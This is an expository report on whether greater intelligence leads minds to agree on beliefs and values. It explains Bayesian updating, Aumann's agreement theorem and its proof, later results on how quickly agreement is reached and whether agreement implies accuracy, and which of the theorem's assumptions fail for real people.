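# Does greater intelligence make minds agree? Theory and evidence on the convergence of beliefs and values

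## What would it mean for intelligent minds to converge?

The question is whether minds come to hold more similar beliefs and values as they become more intelligent. A set of minds converges when their views become less spread out, whatever the cause and whether or not the view they end up sharing is true.

The optimistic answer is that intelligence brings agreement. There are many ways to be wrong and usually only one way to be right, so minds that make fewer mistakes should end up closer together. For natural science, this is a respectable view with a long history. In his Gifford lecture *Bernard Williams and the Absolute Conception of the World*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam describes a version he traces back to C. S. Peirce, in which any intelligent species could move towards agreement on the laws of physics if it framed its hypotheses properly and did the right experiments. Williams,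 a British philosopher, held this view of science but not of ethics. He accepted that people might one day agree about ethics too, but argued that the way things are would not explain their agreement, as it could in physics.

### Intelligence in people and in general

Psychologists measure human intelligence with cognitive tests. Charles Spearman discovered in 1904 that people who do well on one such test tend to do well on all the others, however different the tests look. Deary, Cox and Hill (2021), in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, describe how John Carroll later re-analysed more than 400 studies and found a general component, called *g*, in every one. It accounted for around 40% of the differences in people's performance. Nobody knows what causes *g*, but it is stable. Scores at age 11 correlate at 0.6 to 0.7 with scores at about 80. Deary and colleagues also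 warn that the tests miss much of how people differ. In this report, "cognitive ability" means whatever these tests measure, and it stands in for intelligence in humans.

A test score of this kind ranks a person against other people, so it is hard to apply to anything else. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted an absolute measure because a machine's rank would mean little: some machines may outperform others by orders of magnitude, and the whole distribution shifts as technology improves. In a companion survey, *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), they combined the common features of existing definitions into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) counts this among the definitions closest to a consensus. In practice, researchers also apply human tests to machines. *A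 Definition of AGI* (2025) proposes to judge AI systems with the test batteries that psychologists use on people, taking a well-educated adult as the standard.

Neither definition includes agreement. Legg and Hutter's also puts no limit on what the goals are. Whether intelligence itself limits them is disputed. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

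### Beliefs, values and final values

A belief is about how things are, while a value is about what someone wants or thinks good. For example, "speed cameras reduce road deaths" expresses a belief, and "fewer people should die on the roads" expresses a value.

A final value is something a person wants for its own sake (philosophers often say "intrinsic" or "terminal"), and an instrumental value is something a person wants because it helps to get something else. A chain of questions can separate the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* gives the example of someone asking why it is good to help people in need. Helping meets their needs, and that is good perhaps because it brings them pleasure. If the questions continue, at some point the only answer left is "it just is". The example is about what is good, but the same questions work on what a person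 wants. People stop at different answers. Hedonists stop at pleasure alone, while the philosopher William Frankena's list of things good in themselves includes knowledge, beauty, freedom, adventure and a good reputation.

The distinction between instrumental and final values matters for convergence because instrumental values depend on beliefs. Suppose two people both want fewer road deaths but disagree about speed cameras. A good trial of the cameras could settle their disagreement. If instead one of them wants fewer deaths and the other cares more about being left alone by the state, the same trial might lead them to agree on every fact about cameras but still disagree as much as before about whether to install any. Agreement about policy among intelligent people can therefore come entirely from agreement about facts, so it is weak evidence about what they ultimately want.

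Facts and values can't always be separated. Putnam, drawing on Iris Murdoch, argues that a word like "cruel" describes and judges at once, and that nobody can state its descriptive part without using "cruel" or a synonym. A survey question that contains such a word measures both factual beliefs and values.

### How evidence moves a belief

Beliefs come in degrees. A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim. The person's credence before taking some piece of evidence into account is the prior, and the credence after updating on it is the posterior. Bayes' rule connects the two. For a hypothesis H and evidence E:

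P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains the same operation in two steps. First, the probability of every possibility that the evidence rules out drops to zero. Then the remaining probabilities are scaled up until they sum to 1.

Suppose a bag of marbles is one of two kinds. In a "red" bag 80% of the marbles are red, and in a "mixed" bag 40% are. Ann thinks the two kinds are equally likely, so her prior for "red bag" is 0.5. Before she draws a marble, she assigns a probability of 0.40 to a red bag and a red marble, 0.10 to a red bag and a non-red marble, 0.20 to a mixed bag and a red marble, and 0.30 to a mixed bag and a non-red marble. She draws a red marble, which rules out the two possibilities with a non-red one. She then rescales the remaining 0.40 and 0.20 to sum to 1, so her posterior for "red bag" is 0.40/0.60,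 or about 0.67.

Ben watches the same draw, but his prior for "red bag" was 0.2, so the same arithmetic takes him to 0.33. Neither has made a mistake, yet the gap between them has grown slightly, from 0.30 to 0.33. It closes only with more evidence. If they put the marble back each time and draw five reds in a row, Ann reaches 0.97 and Ben 0.89. If Ben's prior had been exactly zero, no number of red marbles would have changed his belief.

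How much two faultless reasoners must agree depends on their priors, and Bayesians disagree about which priors are reasonable. Subjective Bayesians permit any prior that obeys the laws of probability. Objective Bayesians add requirements, such as spreading credence evenly over possibilities unless there is a reason not to. Aumann's agreement theorem, the best-known formal argument that rational people should agree, assumes that they share a prior.

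Bayes' rule is used to update credences, or degrees of belief, on evidence. A final value, something wanted for its own sake, is not a credence, so the rule can't be used to revise it unless there are truths about what is worth wanting and the evidence bears on them. Philosophers dispute whether such truths exist.

### Average views and the spread of views

Many studies report that more intelligent people are more likely to hold certain views. *Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds* (Hedrih, 2024) describes a survey of more than 15,000 Australian adults in which people with higher intelligence more often endorsed self-direction, benevolence and universalism, and were less likely to value security, tradition and conformity. This correlation doesn't show that intelligent people converge on shared values, because it concerns the average view at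 each level of intelligence, and that average can change without people's views becoming more alike.

A yes/no question makes the point in numbers. Let p be the share of a large group that answers yes. Two members picked at random agree if both say yes, which has probability p², or if both say no, which has probability (1−p)². The chance that they agree is

p² + (1−p)²

If a group's split on a yes-or-no question moves from 50/50 to 70/30, the chance that two randomly chosen members agree rises from 0.50 to 0.58, so the group has converged a little. If the split moves from 80/20 to 60/40, that chance falls from 0.68 to 0.52, although opinion has again shifted by twenty points. Suppose the first split in each case described people with low test scores and the second described people with high scores. Both cases would show a correlation between intelligence and opinion, but in the second case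 the more intelligent people would disagree more with each other. If instead 30% of low scorers and 70% of high scorers say yes, intelligence predicts the answer rather well, but the chance of agreement within each group is the same, 0.58.

Social scientists apply such measures to real opinions. Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2015), in *Culture, Ethnicity and Diversity*, define a country's cultural diversity as the chance that two random people answer a random question from the World Values Survey differently. Their results also show that averages can be very misleading. Across 76 countries, ethnic identity statistically significantly predicted people's answers on 43% of questions, but only 1 to 2% of the variation in answers was between ethnic groups, and the rest was among people of the same group.

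For answers on a scale, the usual measure of spread is the variance. DiMaggio, Evans and Bryson (1996), in *Have Americans' Social Attitudes Become More Polarized?*, describe it as the extent to which two randomly chosen respondents are likely to differ, and they criticize research on changing opinion for looking mostly at central tendencies. For a yes/no question, the variance and the chance of agreement are equivalent measures, since the chance of agreement is 1 minus twice the variance. They also note that opinion can split into two sharp camps within a narrow range. The variance would then be low despite a real division, so it helps to examine the shape of the distribution as well.

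### Four routes to agreement

Suppose that the spread of views in some group really has fallen. There are at least four ways this can happen.

**Independent discovery** happens when people look into a question separately and reach the same answer because it is true. In *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019) calculated how often two people would agree on yes/no questions. If one person is right with probability p and another, independently, with probability q, they agree with probability pq + (1−p)(1−q). Two people who are each right 60% of the time agree on 52% of cases, and two who are each right 90% of the time agree on 82%. Kurvers and colleagues then tested whether more accurate people agree more with everyone else, using data on 101 radiologists reading mammograms, 40 dermatologists judging skin lesions, 90 forecasters of geopolitical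 events and 99 people guessing which of two cities is larger. They found that the best performers gave similar answers, while poor performers made different mistakes. The rank correlation between a person's accuracy and their average agreement with the others was 0.56 for the radiologists and 0.83 or 0.84 in the other three groups.

This is about the strongest evidence for the optimistic thesis, but the relationship holds only where people are right more often than wrong on average. On questions that most people get wrong, more accurate people agree less with others. If the share of a group with the correct view on a yes-or-no question rises from 10% to 50% to 90%, the chance that two members agree falls from 0.82 to 0.50, then returns to 0.82. A group correcting a shared error has to pass through disagreement, so a wide spread of views among able people could be a sign that they are learning.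 Every question in these datasets also had a correct answer that the researchers could look up. Extending the argument to final values would require a further argument that questions about them have correct answers too.

**Exchange of information.** People tell each other what they know. In the bag example, suppose Ann and Ben both start at 0.5. Ann privately draws a red marble and moves to 0.67, while Ben privately draws a marble of another colour and moves to 0.25. If they tell each other what they drew, and each believes the other, both should move to 0.40. This is what anyone with the same prior would believe after seeing both marbles, not the midpoint of their two opinions.

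**Copying and shared sources.** Ben could also skip the drawing and adopt Ann's number. They would then agree, but neither would have learned anything about the bag that Ann didn't already know. Shared sources have a milder form of the same effect. *Impact of correlated information on pioneering decisions*, a paper on how groups choose between alternatives, gives the example of two voters who see some of the same media coverage but read different opinion pieces. To the extent that their views come from the shared coverage, their agreement counts as one observation, not two. Homogenisation is convergence that comes from shared sources, pressures or tools.

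Copying can be hard to distinguish from exchanging information, because it is often sensible to defer to someone who knows more. The difference depends on whether the person being copied had evidence and whether the copier had reason to think so.

**Selection** changes who is in the group, because some people leave and others never get in. If 100 people are split 60/40 on a question and 30 of the minority leave, the chance that two of the remaining people agree rises from 0.52 to about 0.76, even though nobody has changed their mind. Universities, professions and online communities all admit some people and lose others, so selection may explain some of the agreement whenever a study samples experts.

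The optimistic thesis is about agreement that comes from discovering and exchanging information. Copying and selection can produce just as much agreement in any group, clever or not, but that agreement doesn't support the thesis. A rough test is whether the group would have reached a different answer if the facts had been different. If the bag had been of the other kind, people who drew marbles or compared notes would probably have agreed on a different answer, while a group that had purged its dissenters would have agreed on the same one.

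### Evidence that would bear on the question

A useful study would compare how much answers to the same questions vary at different levels of ability. It would be more useful if some questions had known answers, or answers that later events would settle, because researchers could then check whether the more able people had converged on the truth or on something else.

Schooling is a serious confounder in studies of whether intelligence makes people agree. Deary and colleagues report correlations of up to 0.8 between intelligence at about age 11 and national examination results at 16, and people with higher scores also stay in education longer. Intelligent adults therefore tend to have taken many of the same courses and read many of the same books. If their views are unusually alike, researchers need to separate the effect of thinking well from the effect of having studied the same material.

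PsyPost's *Intelligence predicts progressive views but only after college* (2026) describes a study that followed the same people over time, which helps test whether selection explains the link between intelligence and progressive views. At age 17 there was no association between the two, and the teenagers who later enrolled at four-year universities were slightly more traditional than their peers. The later link is therefore very unlikely to be due to universities admitting clever teenagers who were already progressive. It emerged afterwards, though this pattern alone cannot show whether the cause was good arguments, new information or the company of other students. The finding also concerns people's average view, not how much their views differ.

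Disagreement is also informative, especially once innocent explanations have been ruled out. Two able people may disagree only because one has read something the other has not, which is compatible with the optimistic thesis. If they still disagree about a matter of fact after spending weeks laying out their evidence for each other, that is a problem for the thesis. For values, the equivalent problem is two people who agree on every relevant fact and still want different things.

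## What does Aumann's agreement theorem prove?

In the previous section, Ann and Ben each drew a marble from a bag, and they agreed once they had told each other what they drew. The game theorist Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that two people don't need to share their evidence to agree. If they have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal, even if the two have seen completely different things and neither knows what the other saw. Aumann published the result "with some diffidence" because he thought the mathematics trivial once the right definitions were in place.

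### States, partitions and common knowledge

Aumann's model starts with a list of all the ways the world might be. Each item on the list is a *state*, and exactly one is the true state. An *event* is a set of states. For example, "it rains tomorrow" is the set of all states in which it rains tomorrow. The common prior gives every state a probability.

A person's information is a *partition*, which divides the states into groups. The person can tell which group contains the true state but can't tell the states within a group apart. The computer scientist Aaronson (2015), in *Common Knowledge and Aumann’s Agreement Theorem*, gives the example of a stranger who is an old man, an old woman, a young man or a young woman, each with a prior probability of 25%. One observer finds out the stranger's sex and the other finds out the stranger's age. If the stranger is an old woman, the first observer's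 group is {old woman, young woman} and the second's is {old woman, old man}. The first is certain that the stranger is a woman, while the second puts the chance at 50%. In general, a person's posterior for an event A, given a group G, is

P(A and G) / P(G)

This is Bayes' rule again, with the group as the evidence.

Common knowledge is much stronger than everyone knowing something. Suppose two children have muddy foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not her own. Both know that at least one forehead is muddy. Their teacher now announces this fact and asks whether either child knows that her own forehead is muddy. Both say no. When the teacher asks again, both say yes, because each has worked out that if her own forehead were clean, the other child would have seen that and said yes the first time. Both children already knew what the teacher announced, but until the announcement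 neither could be sure that the other knew it.

Aumann turned this idea into a definition. His procedure starts with the true state and adds every state that person 1 can't distinguish from it. It then adds every state that person 2 can't distinguish from any of those, returns to person 1, and continues until there is nothing left to add. Each round corresponds to one more layer of "she knows that he knows". An event is common knowledge if it includes every state in the resulting set. The sets produced from all possible starting states form a partition called the *meet* of the two people's partitions. In the example of the stranger, the procedure soon takes in all four states, so the two observers have no common knowledge beyond what they knew at the start.

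### The proof

Let M be the set in the meet that contains the true state. Suppose it is common knowledge that person 1's posterior for an event A is q₁ and that person 2's is q₂.

1. Since q₁ is common knowledge, person 1 would have the posterior q₁ in every state in M.
2. M is made up of whole groups from person 1's partition. The procedure that builds M never takes in part of a group and leaves the rest.
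3. For each of these groups G, P(A and G) / P(G) = q₁, so P(A and G) = q₁ × P(G).
4. Adding up these equations over all the groups in M gives P(A and M) = q₁ × P(M), so q₁ = P(A and M) / P(M).
5. The same steps for person 2 give q₂ = P(A and M) / P(M). The right-hand side is the same, so q₁ = q₂.

The last step requires the common prior. If the two people had different priors, each would have a different P, and the two fractions could differ. The next section covers the large dispute over whether real people have a common prior.

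The proof also shows that the credence they agree on is P(A and M) / P(M). An outsider who shared their prior and knew only what is common knowledge between them would have the same credence. This outsider may know much less than the two people know together.

### Knowing each other's credences is not enough

Aumann gives an example in which two people know each other's posteriors and still disagree. There are four equally likely states, a, b, c and d. Person 1 can tell {a, b} from {c, d}, and person 2 can tell {a, b, c} from {d}. The event in question is {a, d}, and the true state is a.

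Person 1 knows that the state is a or b. One of these is in the event, so person 1's posterior is 1/2. Person 2 knows that the state is a, b or c, so person 2's posterior is 1/3.

Each can work out the other's number. Person 1 knows that in either a or b, person 2 cannot tell a, b and c apart and so would say 1/3. Person 2 knows that person 1 has narrowed the state down to either {a, b} or {c, d}, and that person 1 would say 1/2 in both cases.

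Person 1 knows person 2's posterior, but person 2 doesn't know that person 1 knows it. As far as person 2 can tell, the state might be c. In that case person 1 would know only that it was c or d, and wouldn't know whether person 2's posterior was 1/3 (in c) or 1 (in d). The posteriors are therefore not common knowledge, and the theorem doesn't apply.

The two people now tell each other their probabilities. Person 2 says "1/3". In state d person 2 would have said "1", so both can rule out d, and each knows that the other has done so. Person 1 had already ruled out d and still says "1/2", but person 2 can now learn from this answer. If the state were c, person 1 would know it, since d is ruled out, and would say "0". Person 2 therefore rules out c, which leaves a and b, and moves to 1/2.

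| | States still possible on public information | Person 1's credence | Person 2's credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone speaks | a, b, c, d | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| After person 2 says "1/3" | a, b, c | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| After person 1 says "1/2" | a, b | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Person 1 never changed their estimate and learned nothing about the state from hearing "1/3". The announcement still ended the disagreement, because it changed what person 2 could learn from person 1's next answer.

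### What happens if they keep talking?

The theorem does not establish whether credences ever become common knowledge. Aumann thought they would through conversation, and sketched how with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely at the start. Two people each toss it once. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can infer the other's toss, and both move to 1/2.

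If they each toss the coin four times, and one gets three heads and the other gets one, their credences are again 2/3 and 1/3. But suppose neither knows how many tosses the other had. A credence of 2/3 could come from one toss, four tosses or more, so each may reasonably give more weight to their own credence. They would then have to update based on how many tosses the other probably had, announce their new credences and update again. Aumann argued that this would continue until their credences were equal.

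*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) proved that such a process ends in agreement if each person's partition has finitely many groups. As Aaronson explains, while the two people's credences differ, an announcement must eventually split a group in someone's partition into smaller ones. Bayesians never forget, so the pieces never rejoin, and a finite number of states allows only a finite number of splits. Once the announcements no longer teach either person anything, their credences are common knowledge, and Aumann's theorem implies that they are equal.

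Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that, for any number n, two people exchanging credences can repeat the same conflicting numbers for n−1 steps and then suddenly agree. Four decades later, in *Rational Dialogues* (2023), they proved that almost any finite exchange of opinions could be the beginning of a conversation between two perfect Bayesians with a common prior. The only exception is when one of them says 0 or 1. The other must then agree at once, because certainty amounts to claiming a proof. In one of their examples, the two people agree on 1/4 for four announcements in a row and then both jump to 3/4.

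They build these conversations backwards from the final agreement. For each earlier announcement, they add states, with probabilities chosen so that the speaker would have announced the same number after seeing anything else. That announcement therefore reveals nothing, and the surprise comes in a later one.

A transcript of two intelligent people repeating opposite opinions to each other for an hour therefore can't prove that either is irrational or that their priors differ. The 2023 theorem only establishes what is possible, though. Its states and probabilities are constructed for the purpose, and it gives no reason to think that ordinary stubbornness has this explanation.

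### Nobody should be able to predict the next disagreement

In *Disagreement is unpredictable*, the economist Hanson (2002) found a result that applies during a conversation, not just at its end. Suppose Alice and Bob are Bayesians with a common prior, and Alice has both a current estimate of something and an expected value for Bob's later estimate of it. If it is common knowledge that her expected value for Bob's estimate is at least as large as her own estimate, then the two are equal. The same holds if it is common knowledge that it is no larger. So Alice can't tell Bob, "I expect your estimate to be lower than mine."

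The proof resembles Aumann's. The averages of X, Y and Z over the set M are equal, since each comes from dividing up the same states in a different way. So Z − X averages zero over M, and if it is never negative, it must be zero everywhere in M. The result holds even if Alice or Bob gets new private information in the meantime, which can prevent the other processes from converging.

The four-state example obeys the rule. When person 2 says "1/3", person 2 considers a, b and c equally likely. Person 1 will reply "1/2" in a or b and "0" in c. The average of 1/2, 1/2 and 0 is 1/3, which is what person 2 said.

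Bayesians with a common prior would respond to each other's opinions in a way that would be bizarre in ordinary life. Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* gives an example in which Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice replies that she puts it at 90%. Most people in Alice's place would hope to move him to 10% or 15%. If the two are Bayesians with a common prior, she should expect his new estimate to be 90% on average. It might be 85% or 95%, depending on what else he knows, but she can't predict whether it will be higher or lower than hers.

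This is consistent with the 2023 theorem, which allows two rational people to disagree in the same direction many times in a row. Similarly, a fair coin can land heads ten times in a row, but nobody can reliably predict that it will. A single persistent disagreement is therefore weak evidence against the model. It would be much stronger evidence if people correctly predicted, across many arguments, which way their opponents would disagree with them. Hanson thought his result was easier to test than the earlier ones for this sort of reason, though still "far from easy".

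### How long does agreement take?

The process of reaching agreement may end after finitely many steps and still take longer than a human life. Aaronson suspected that this was why honest, rational people disagree, but when he tried to show it, he found that agreement doesn't require such a long exchange.

He asked for approximate agreement, meaning that the two credences are within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. If Alice and Bob take turns announcing their current credences, they need at most

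1 / (δε²)

messages. To get within 0.25 of each other with probability 0.75, 64 messages are enough. To get within 0.1 with probability 0.9, they need at most 1,000. The bound is the same whether they know ten relevant facts or ten billion.

The argument uses the average square of a person's credence, taken over all possible states. When Alice announces her credence, Bob updates his to take hers into account. The average square of his new credence exceeds that of hers by exactly the average squared difference between the two. If the two credences still differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, the increase is more than δε². The same happens when Bob replies. But credences lie between 0 and 1, so the average square cannot exceed 1, and there can be at most 1/(δε²) such steps.

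An exact credence might have endless decimal places, which could carry a great deal of information. Aaronson therefore also considered messages of only two bits. Alice and Bob imagine an onlooker, Charlie, who shares their prior and hears everything they say but has no evidence of his own. In each message, the speaker says only whether their estimate is "high", "low" or "medium" compared with Charlie's. The number of messages is still of order 1/(δε²), so for a fixed δ the conversation takes order 1/ε² bits. The constant in this proof is 3,072, which Aaronson did not try to reduce. It raises the guaranteed maximum for the first case above from 64 messages to about 197,000.

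The bound covers the number of messages but not the computation each one requires. To interpret a single "high", Bob has to consider every state Alice might be in and what she would have said in each, given everything said so far. With n relevant yes/no facts, there can be 2ⁿ states. Aaronson designed a shortcut based on random sampling, in which the number of steps doesn't grow with n. But even for ε = δ = 1/2, it needs more than 2^36,864 sampling and evaluation steps, vastly more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He expected better methods to reduce this number, and it doesn't prove that the task itself is this hard. Still, a mind far more intelligent than any human could be unable to hold this conversation by this method.

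A second limitation is that the probability 1 − δ comes from the prior that Alice and Bob share. The theorem therefore establishes that both expect to agree when they start the conversation. If the true state is one that they both considered almost impossible, they might need far longer to agree.

Aaronson concluded that communication is not the main obstacle to agreement, and that the assumption of a common prior deserves most of the suspicion.

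### Agreement without a shared prior

More recent work drops the prior. In *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024), the two parties are a doctor and a predictive model. The model was trained on data from far more patients than the doctor will ever see, but the doctor notices things that are hard to record as data, such as how a patient reacts to touch. Each day, the two take turns making predictions about a new case until their predictions are within ε of each other, and then they learn the outcome.

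The doctor and the model each have to satisfy a condition that Collina and colleagues call *conversation calibration*. For example, on the days when the doctor said 40% in one round and the model answered 70% in the next, the outcome should have occurred 70% of the time. The same has to hold for every other pair of numbers, in every round, and for the doctor's answers to the model. A Bayesian with a correct prior meets the condition automatically, but a much simpler reasoner can meet it too. Collina and colleagues give an efficient method for making any predictive model meet it approximately.

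If both parties are calibrated in this way, then over a long enough run of days, they agree within ε after at most 1/(δε²) rounds on at least a fraction 1 − δ of the days. This matches Aaronson's rate under much weaker assumptions. Their final predictions also have a lower squared error than either party's first predictions, and longer conversations bring larger improvements. If they exchange only recommended actions, such as which treatment to order, and stop when each considers the other's choice nearly as good as their own, the bound falls to 1/(δε) rounds. The results extend to larger groups.

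This version comes closest to supporting the optimistic thesis about intelligence, because people can practise calibration and researchers can measure it. But it requires a long series of similar cases with known outcomes, which exists for diagnosis and weather forecasting but not for a question such as whether a new technology will cause a catastrophe this century. Even with such a series, the guarantee covers most days in it, not any particular conversation.

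### Agreement is not truth

Alice looks at one of two fair coins that have been tossed, and Bob looks at the other. Someone asks them how likely the coins are to match. Whatever Alice sees, Bob's coin is equally likely to match it or not, so she says 1/2. Bob says 1/2 for the same reason. Neither learns anything from the other's answer, so they could repeat these answers forever without finding out whether the coins match. Their credences are equal and common knowledge, as the theorem requires, but they would have to share other information, such as which side each of them saw, to learn the answer.

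*Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) uses this example to distinguish agreement from accuracy, which it defines as closeness to what the two would believe if they pooled everything they knew. This is a weaker standard than truth, since even pooled evidence can mislead, but two people can agree without meeting it.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that such cases are rare in a mathematical sense. With probability 1, their process takes two people in a single step to the credence they would have reached by pooling their information. For example, suppose Bob's coin lands heads 51% of the time instead of 50%. Alice now says 0.51 if she sees heads and 0.49 if she sees tails, so Bob can tell from her answer how her coin landed.

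This is not very reassuring for people, who don't report their credences that precisely or interpret them that carefully. If Alice rounds hers to the nearest 10%, the one-step result no longer helps her and Bob. Hanson makes the related point that the single step in such results can require an enormous amount of information.

The coins are *complements*, meaning that neither is informative alone but together they determine the answer. The same can happen in real problems. Suppose one doctor knows which of two drugs a patient takes, another knows which of two gene variants the patient has, and each drug is safe only with a different one of the variants. If the doctors compare only their overall estimates of the risk, both may stay at 50%. People from different specialities probably face this problem more often than people with the same training, because they are more likely to know different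 parts of the answer.

*Substitutes* are the opposite case, where each piece of information is worth less to someone who already has the other. Two readings of the same thermometer are an extreme example. Frongillo and colleagues proved that agreement does imply accuracy if the two people's pieces of information are substitutes and would remain so after any partial disclosure. If ε is a quarter of the average squared gap between their estimates, each person's average squared distance from the pooled answer is at most 10ε^(1/3).

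The cube root makes this a loose guarantee. It ensures a typical error of no more than 0.1 only if the two estimates are typically within about 0.00006 of each other, though real pairs may do much better than the bound. The condition also keeps two people who have come close to agreement fairly close. Without the condition, they can nearly agree for a long time and then disagree sharply, much as the pair who kept saying 1/4 suddenly jumped to 3/4.

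Whether two people count as nearly agreeing also depends on how the distance between their beliefs is measured. If Alice puts the chance of a disaster at one in a hundred and Bob at one in ten billion, the squared difference between their estimates is tiny, although they disagree enormously about how much to worry. Frongillo and colleagues extended their results to other measures, including one that treats this as a large disagreement.

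*Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) proposes a weaker condition that doesn't depend on a prior. It compares the two parties with a set of rival predictors that can see both parties' information. Whenever some rival can beat a constant guess, one of the two parties must also be able to beat that guess, at least slightly, using only its own information. If this condition holds and each party learns well enough from its own data, exchanging predictions eventually makes the parties about as accurate as the best rival.

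Linear predictors, which take a weighted sum of the facts, satisfy the condition. So Bayesians who share a correct prior, whatever it is, and reach agreement this way predict at least about as well as the best linear predictor with access to all their information. They need the conversation to do this. Collina and colleagues construct a case in which no formula for combining the two parties' first predictions can match a linear predictor that has all the facts.

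On the question of the two coins, the best linear predictor says 1/2 every time. Alice and Bob match it perfectly.

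## Which assumptions of the theorem fail for real people?

Aaronson thought the common prior was the most suspect assumption, but real people fail to meet others too. Aumann's proof also requires common knowledge of credences and relies on several assumptions about reasoning that he did not state. People who fall slightly short of common knowledge can disagree only slightly, but people who start with different views of what the evidence means may disagree forever.

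### Nearly common knowledge

Common knowledge has infinitely many layers, and people can doubt any of them. Bob may have misheard Alice's number, or Alice may suspect that he did. The game theorists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet therefore replaced knowledge with strong belief. A person *p-believes* something if they give it a probability of at least p. Something is common p-belief if everyone p-believes it, everyone p-believes that everyone p-believes it, and so on. Zvika Neeman later refined their result, and *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (2025) states the refined version: if people with a common prior have common p-belief of their posteriors, those posteriors differ by at most 1 − p. With p = 0.95, two people's posteriors can differ by at most five percentage points.

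Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, measure the doubt with two numbers. Suppose Alice and Bob have just exchanged credences over a bad phone line. The first number, δ, limits how badly each of them can misjudge whether they are in this situation. The second, ε, limits the chance that, in this situation, their credences are not the ones in question. If 3δ + 2ε is no more than 1, the two credences differ by at most

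(2δ + ε) / (1 + δ)

which is never more than 2(δ + ε). If δ and ε are both 0.02, the largest possible gap is about 0.06.

Alice and Bob don't need to give exact numbers either. If it is common knowledge only that each credence lies in some range, the two ranges must overlap. For example, it can't be common knowledge that Alice's credence is above 0.6 and Bob's is below 0.4. Pawlowitsch and colleagues also prove that if Alice and Bob can each guess the other's credence with a typical error of 0.01, averaged over all possible states, then their credences on a yes/no question typically differ by no more than 0.1.

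These results need the doubt to be small at every layer, not just the first few. Lipman (1995), in *Approximately Common Priors*, considered people whose priors differ but rule out the same states. He showed that for any finite number N, there is another model in which people have a common prior and the same first N layers of beliefs about each other's beliefs as in the original model. So if people think only five layers deep, you can't tell from those layers whether they share a prior.

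A public event can create all the layers of common knowledge at once, as the teacher's announcement did for the children with muddy foreheads. People who know each other's opinions by hearsay may be far from common knowledge, but two people who tell each other their credences face to face are probably close to it. A lack of common knowledge is therefore a poor explanation of large disagreements in long, open arguments.

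### Four assumptions that Aumann did not state

The philosopher Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, found four assumptions that Aumann's proof uses but his summary of the theorem leaves out. It has to be common knowledge that:

1. a particular prior is the one they share;
2. each of them updates on it by Bayes' rule;
3. anyone who knows something also knows that they know it;
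4. nobody updates on anything false.

Each assumption is stronger than it may seem. For example, the usual argument for a common prior is that rational people with the same evidence should have the same beliefs. At most, this shows that they share a prior, not that they know which one it is or that each knows that the other knows.

Lederman has an example with six states, which can be told as the roll of a die. Two people, Evens and Odds, want to know whether the number is even. Evens has the prior that the die is fair and learns only which of the pairs 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6 contains the number, so Evens always says 1/2. Odds learns only whether the number is low (1–3) or high (4–6). If it is low, Odds has the same prior as Evens and says 1/3, because only one of the three low numbers is even. If it is high, Odds has a different prior, which gives 5 a probability of 4/9 and every other number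 1/9. The high numbers then have a total probability of 6/9, of which 4 and 6 make up 2/9, so Odds says 1/3 again. Both know the setup, so it is common knowledge that Evens says 1/2 and Odds says 1/3.

Now suppose the number is 1. Evens and Odds have the same prior and have both updated it correctly on true information. They still disagree, and neither has a reason to change their mind. Odds knows that they share a prior but can't rule out that the number is 3. If it were 3, Evens would think it might be 4, and so would think that Odds might have the other prior. It is therefore not common knowledge that they share a prior. Lederman adds that even if this were common knowledge, they could still disagree if it were not also common knowledge which prior they share.

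The die roll is an artificial way to represent an ordinary situation, in which people are unsure how others think. The example also weakens a popular argument against common priors. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, argued that people with common priors could never publicly disagree, and that since apparently rational people often do, the assumption must be wrong. According to Lederman, this conclusion doesn't follow without the four extra assumptions. Scientists who trained together may have the same prior even if they still disagree after decades of debate.

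Lederman shows that weakening any one of the four assumptions can allow disagreement, though he does not show that this is why real scientists disagree. The second and fourth assumptions are plainly false of people, who misremember, believe false reports and update badly, and everyone knows this about everyone else. If Alice says "90%" and Bob suspects that she has misread her evidence, he can reasonably adjust his own estimate less than the theorem implies.

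### Should everyone have the same prior?

The common prior became standard in economics through the game theorist John Harsanyi, who used it in 1967 and 1968 to analyse games in which players lack information about each other. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* describes the "Harsanyi doctrine" as the view that all people are created equal in how they assess probabilities in the absence of information. The argument for it is that if two people believe different things, there should be some reason for the difference. Education, experience and conversations all count as information, so if two people had no information, nothing would justify a difference in their beliefs.

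Many economists also had a practical reason to assume common priors. They feared that a model that allowed any priors could fit almost any behaviour, and so would have no explanatory power.

Subjectivists reject the doctrine of a common prior. In the statistician Leonard Savage's theory, a person's probabilities and utilities (numbers for how much they want each outcome) both come from that person's preferences between options. Morris asked why economists accepted that utilities were personal but not that probabilities were. Savage's axioms give no more reason to expect two rational people to have the same prior than to expect them to like the same food.

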